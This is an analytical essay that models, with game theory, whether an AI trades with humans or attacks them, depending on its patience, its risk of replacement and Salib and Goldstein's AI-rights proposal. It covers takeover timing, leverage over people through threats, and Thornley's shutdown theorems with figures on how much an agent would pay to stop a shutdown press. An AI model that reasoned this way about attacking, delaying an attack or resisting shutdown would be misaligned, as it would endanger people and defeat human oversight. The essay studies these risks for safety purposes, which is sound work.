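An AI can fail the test even if it has no time preference, because a risk of shutdown works like a discount rate. If a perfectly patient AI expects a 50% chance each year that its developer will replace it, and gains nothing after that, it values daily trade at only about 1,600 and does better by attacking. Trading and attacking are equally good for it when the risk is about 20% a year, and developers routinely retire models faster than that.

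Salib and Goldstein present the right to sue over damage mainly as support for contracts, because an offer from someone who may freely destroy you is closer to a threat. By this calculation, the right also matters because protection from arbitrary deletion lengthens the AI's horizon. Without that protection, the right to trade may not be worth enough to keep the peace.

A known retirement date undermines cooperation for a different reason. On the last day, an AI compares a payoff of 5,000 for attacking with 3 for cooperating, and attacks. Its owners expect this and attack a day earlier, the AI expects that, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Yet their appendix has a three-round example in which both sides cooperate for 4 a round, although an attack yields 10. Cooperation holds there because an attacker's total is 10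 whenever it attacks, so it loses what it earned in earlier rounds. If it could keep the 8 from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18, compared with 12 for cooperating throughout.

Even two perfectly patient sides may fight. If the other side is about to attack, trading brings 0 and attacking brings 1,000, so mutual attack is an equilibrium at any discount factor (δ). But a more patient AI will keep trading at a higher risk of attack. Suppose an AI fears an attack today but expects trade to continue forever if neither side attacks today. With δ at 0.9999, it trades unless it thinks an attack is more than 96% likely. That threshold falls to 50% at 0.9995 and 31% at 0.99945.

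Salib and Goldstein argue that the large gains from trade make cooperation the natural choice, citing a standard criterion called risk dominance. In a game like this one, trade is risk-dominant if each side would choose it when it thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack. This holds only if δ is above 0.9995, which with daily rounds means a discount rate below about 20% a year. Between 20% and 24%, peace is possible but fragile.

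A recurring fear of attack is more dangerous than a one-time fear. If a perfectly patient AI believes there is a 0.06% chance of attack each day, its expected gains from trade fall to about 5,000, and it has as much reason to strike as to wait. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights before they are capable of attacking, to convince them that people intend to cooperate.

### Contracts and reputation

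Patience matters much less for each individual trade. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. An honest trade gives each side 3, and no trade leaves each with 1. With a contract, a court cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0 does better by trading honestly.

Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggests that reputation could provide much of this enforcement without courts. Salib replies that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other often, and that large economies also need law. Reputation also requires some patience. If a cheated seller never trades with the buyer again, cheating brings the buyer 5 now and 1 in every later round, and honesty does at least as well only when δ is at least 0.5. Contracts can therefore replace patience in ordinary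 business, but not in the decision whether to attack, because an attack also removes the courts that enforce them.

### When patience makes conflict more likely

In Salib and Goldstein's model, the winner of a conflict receives 5,000 once. But a victorious AI would control factories, power stations and computers that keep producing, so the value of winning would depend on how patient the AI is.

We can allow for this by splitting the expected gain from attacking into an immediate part, L, and a lasting part, w, which arrives in every later round. If peace brings c per round, it beats attack when

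c > (1−δ) × L + δ × w

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the immediate and lasting gains, and patience shifts the weight towards the lasting ones. In Salib and Goldstein's model, L is 5,000, w is 0 and c is 3, so patience makes peace more attractive. If fighting brings heavy losses at first but victory then yields more per round than peace, patience makes war more attractive. If an AI gained 5,000 from an attack and 5 in each later round, it would attack at any discount factor, because both gains are above 3.

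McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied a case in which patience favours war. (The "shadow of the future" is the weight given to expected future dealings in a present decision.) Two rivals compete for a prize in every round, and each must spend money on arms to protect itself from the other. They can share the prize or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of that round's prize, but the winner takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms. Patient rivals fight because the savings on arms eventually outweigh the damage.

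In the experiment, the prize was 100 points, each side's arms cost 30 and a fight destroyed 30. Sharing gave each player 20 points a round. Fighting had an expected value of 5 points in the first round and 50 in each later round. According to the formula, players should share if the chance that the game continues after each round is below one in three, and fight if it is higher.

| Chance of another round | Expected total from sharing | Expected total from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs who stayed at peace |
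|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The 72 players, recruited at a Californian university, saw the neutral words "split" and "flip" instead of the language of war. Either player could start a fight alone, so few pairs stayed at peace. The jump between 0 and 0.5 appeared in every session, regardless of the order of the games. The small rise between 0.5 and 0.75 could be due to chance, even though the advantage of fighting was much larger at 0.75.

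This doesn't contradict the usual result that a long future supports cooperation. That result relies on a threat to punish cheating later, and a rival who has lost everything can't punish anyone. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents an earlier model in which conflict wastes more when the rivals value the future more, and when their resources can grow faster. Many people expect an economy run by advanced AI to grow fast.

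*The Costs of Conflict* disputes one assumption behind these results, that a fight does the same damage however heavily armed the two sides are. In McBride and Skaperdas's formula, doubling each side's arms spending from 15 to 30 lowers the dividing line from 1/2 to 1/3, so less patience is enough to cause a war. If the doubled arms also doubled the damage from 30 to 60, the line would stay at 1/2. Heavily armed, patient rivals can therefore keep the peace more easily when their weapons would ruin what they are fighting over.

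Salib and Goldstein reply that a victorious AI would produce less than a trading one because it would have lost its human partners. They rely on comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better than people gains by leaving them the work it values least, such as maintaining server farms, and spending its own time on something more valuable. This would keep w below c. They accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, or if it has so much computing power that it could do this work without giving up anything else. The disagreement is mainly about what people would still contribute, and a more patient AI would give more weight to the future difference between w and c, whichever is larger.

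### A patient agent can wait for a better moment

An AI may also expect to grow stronger. In this example, the daily trade is still worth 3, and an attack brings 5,000 if made within the next five years and 30,000 if made later. The table gives present values for three discount rates.

| Yearly discount rate | Attack now | Trade for five years, then attack | Trade forever | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
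| 100% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,600 | Attack now |
| 5% | 5,000 | 28,400 | 22,400 | Attack in five years |
| 3% | 5,000 | 31,000 | 37,000 | Trade forever |

For five years, people could not tell apart the agents with discount rates of 5% and 3%. If people suspected the 5% agent's plan, they would have a reason to attack first, while they still had the advantage. A weakening side has more to fear from waiting if it cares more about the future. Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger, known as the Thucydides trap, and expect gains from trade to reduce it.

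### Patience as bargaining power

Peace usually leaves more to divide than war does. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from war, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. The example doesn't specify how they would divide the remaining 20%.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how patience can settle this. Two players take turns to propose a division of some gain, and each rejection costs them a round. A player accepts any offer at least as good as what it could get by waiting to make its own. The two acceptance conditions have a single solution, in which the player who proposes first gets

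(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other player's. If an AI has a factor of 0.99 and a human has 0.95, the AI gets 0.05/0.0595, or 84%, when it goes first. When the human goes first, the AI still gets 83%. With equal factors of 0.95, whoever went first would get 51%. If the two sides bargained this way over the 20% that a war would destroy, the patient AI would end up with about 57% of all resources.

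When offers follow each other quickly, the split depends only on the ratio between the two sides' discount rates. An AI with a 1% rate bargaining with a human at 5% gets about five-sixths of the gain, and it would get the same share if the rates were 0.1% and 0.5%. An AI that is much more patient than people could therefore get most of the gain even if people were quite patient too.

Replacement risk reverses a patient AI's bargaining advantage. Suppose a perfectly patient AI has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, and the human can make the same deal with its successor. If the human discounts at 5% a year, the AI gets only about 7% of the gain from the deal. Whoever controls the replacement schedule therefore has most of the bargaining power, whatever the AI's goals are.

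By driving a hard bargain, a patient AI can also give a less patient partner more reason to fight. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side 3 instead of 1, a combined gain of 4. If a patient AI takes five-sixths of this gain, it earns 4.33 a day and humans earn 1.67. The AI would then keep trading at any discount rate up to 37% a year, but humans would prefer to attack at any rate above 13%, compared with 24% under an equal split.

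In Rubinstein's game, the players agree immediately because each knows how patient the other is. Without that knowledge, a player may hold out to look patient. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that when both sides give more weight to future payoffs, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side bargains harder over terms it will have to live with for a long time.

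### Patience and the shutdown button

People may also want to switch an agent off when it would rather continue. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The first theorem links an agent's preferences to whether it leaves the button alone, tries to prevent a press or tries to cause one. An agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions, which include transitive preferences, preferences between two options that don't depend on what else is available, and planning by backward induction. The second theorem suggests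 that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

The third concerns patience. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose an agent earns 10 at every step while it is running. People are 50% likely to press the button at some known step, and the agent can give up something now to reduce this to 10%. It will give up as much as 40% of the present value of everything it would earn from that step on. The last column shows whether the same agent would take on a useful project that requires 100 now and returns 200 after 50 steps.

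| Discount factor per step | Most it would pay if the press is 100 steps away | Most it would pay if the press is at the next step | Takes on the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 36 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 76 | No |
| 0.99 | 146 | 396 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 3,619 | 3,996 | Yes |

The project becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.986. An agent with that factor would give up as much as 73, more than it earns in seven steps, to influence a button press 100 steps away. In this example, no discount factor makes an agent willing to take on the project but indifferent to the button.

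Impatience doesn't remove the motive either. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 ignores a distant button press but would still give up more than three steps' worth of reward to avoid one at the next step.

Developers might avoid the result of Thornley's proof by training an agent to dislike interfering with the button, since the proof assumes that the agent has no such dislike. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that they had made the dislike strong and general enough. Patience makes this harder because a more patient agent needs a stronger dislike. A dislike equivalent to a loss of 100 would stop the agent with a discount factor of 0.986, which would accept a loss of only up to 73 to interfere with the button. It would not stop the agent with a factor of 0.99, which would accept a loss of up to 146.

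The theorems describe what an agent would be willing to do and don't show whether it would succeed. An agent that would give up 3,619 to protect itself is harmless if nothing it can do affects the shutdown button. Patience makes secure shutdown controls more important, but it doesn't determine whether they work.

### Building in impatience

If patience makes an agent harder to switch off, developers might try to give it a steep discount rate. Supporters also argue that this would make market incentives more effective, because an impatient agent would spend what it earned and have to keep earning, while a patient one would save until it no longer needed customers. An impatient agent also wouldn't start a long campaign that displeased people today.

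Critics reply that an agent's power matters more than its discount rate, because a sufficiently capable machine will get control of whatever people use to reward or punish it. They conclude that developers should give it the right goals in the first place. Supporters answer that people's wishes will change in ways nobody can program in advance, and that trade would let people keep influencing what the machine does. Critics think a machine designed to follow instructions would solve that problem more directly.

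A further weakness of the proposal is that steep discounting reduces the incentive that was supposed to keep the AI cooperative. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that discounts at 100% a year values daily trade forever at about 1,600, far less than the 5,000 it could get from an immediate attack. Steep discounting deters only attacks that require a sacrifice long beforehand. Suppose the AI must give up 1,000 now to prepare an attack, and can keep trading until it is ready. It would then gain about 3,400 more by attacking than by continuing to trade. If preparation takes one year, that extra gain is worth 1,700 today, so the AI prepares. If it takes three years, the gain is worth about 430 today, so the AI doesn't.

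Steep discounting would therefore offer some protection against plans that take a lot of time and resources, but it would also make quick opportunities more tempting. It would suit a system that people can reliably prevent from seizing anything at short notice, and could be dangerous otherwise.

Developers would also have to decide what the AI discounts. If it cared about people's welfare but discounted that welfare faster than people do, it could credibly threaten them with a terrible future, because it would hardly mind carrying out the threat. If it discounted their welfare more slowly, it could threaten to delay things they wanted soon. An AI that wanted for people whatever they want for themselves would avoid both problems, even if it didn't discount its own rewards at all.

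### Promises of later payment

People might try to keep an AI cooperative by promising to reward it later, but this would have little effect on an AI that discounts the future steeply. At a discount rate of 50% a year, a promise of $1,000 in ten years is worth about $17 today. People who can invest at 5% would have to set aside $614 now to keep that promise, so offering the AI $50 immediately would cost them far less and be worth more to the AI. An AI with a 5% discount rate would value the same promise at the full $614, or at $307 if it thought there was an even chance that people would break it. Even $307 may be too high under current law because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI can't enforce a contract and its owner may take anything it earns.

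Property rights could make later payments attractive even to an impatient AI, because it could sell its claim to a patient investor. An investor certain of being paid would pay $614 for the claim, and the AI could spend this at once. But the AI would then lose nothing by misbehaving. If the payment depended on the AI's good behaviour, the investor would foresee this risk and offer much less. A promise of later payment can therefore deter an AI only while it holds the claim, and an impatient AI places little value on a payment it has to wait for.

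Small instalments work better, but only if the AI is patient enough. Each daily trade in the model creates a total of 6, and humans would get 1 without trading, so they can offer the AI at most 5 a day. An AI that discounts at more than 44% a year would still prefer to attack for an immediate 5,000, so gains from trade can't keep the peace, and people have to make attacking harder or less rewarding. Humans left with 1 a day would also prefer to attack unless their own discount rate was below about 8%.

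### Repeated games as a test

Researchers can test whether agents take future rounds into account by having them play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Dal Bó did this with people in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, deciding at random whether each game continued. Players were significantly less likely to exploit each other when the chance of another round was higher, and the size of the effect was close to what theory predicts.

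In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The chance of a match ending after each round varied between tournaments. Google's models tended to exploit cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. When explaining their moves, the models often mentioned how long the match was likely to last. The differences between developers suggest that other factors besides the expected length of the match also affected how the models played.

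These games measure how a model responds to the risk that a match will end, rather than its time preference. When a match is likely to end soon, even a perfectly patient player has less reason to cooperate. The rounds also follow each other almost immediately, so a model that discounted at 50% a year should play the same way as one that didn't discount at all. The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most widely discussed games in the social sciences, so a model may have learned from its training text that players should cooperate in long relationships.

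McBride and Skaperdas's game would help separate this kind of recall from reasoning about the payoffs. Their experiment used the same chances of continuing as Dal Bó's (0, 0.5 and 0.75), but in their game a higher chance of continuing favours fighting. Researchers could give a model both this game and Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma in neutral wording. If the model cooperated more in both as the chance of another round rose, it would probably be applying a general rule about long relationships. If it cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma but fought more in the other game, it would be responding to how future rounds affected the payoffs in each. To test patience itself, researchers would have to keep the chance of another round fixed and vary how long the model waited before it could use its winnings.
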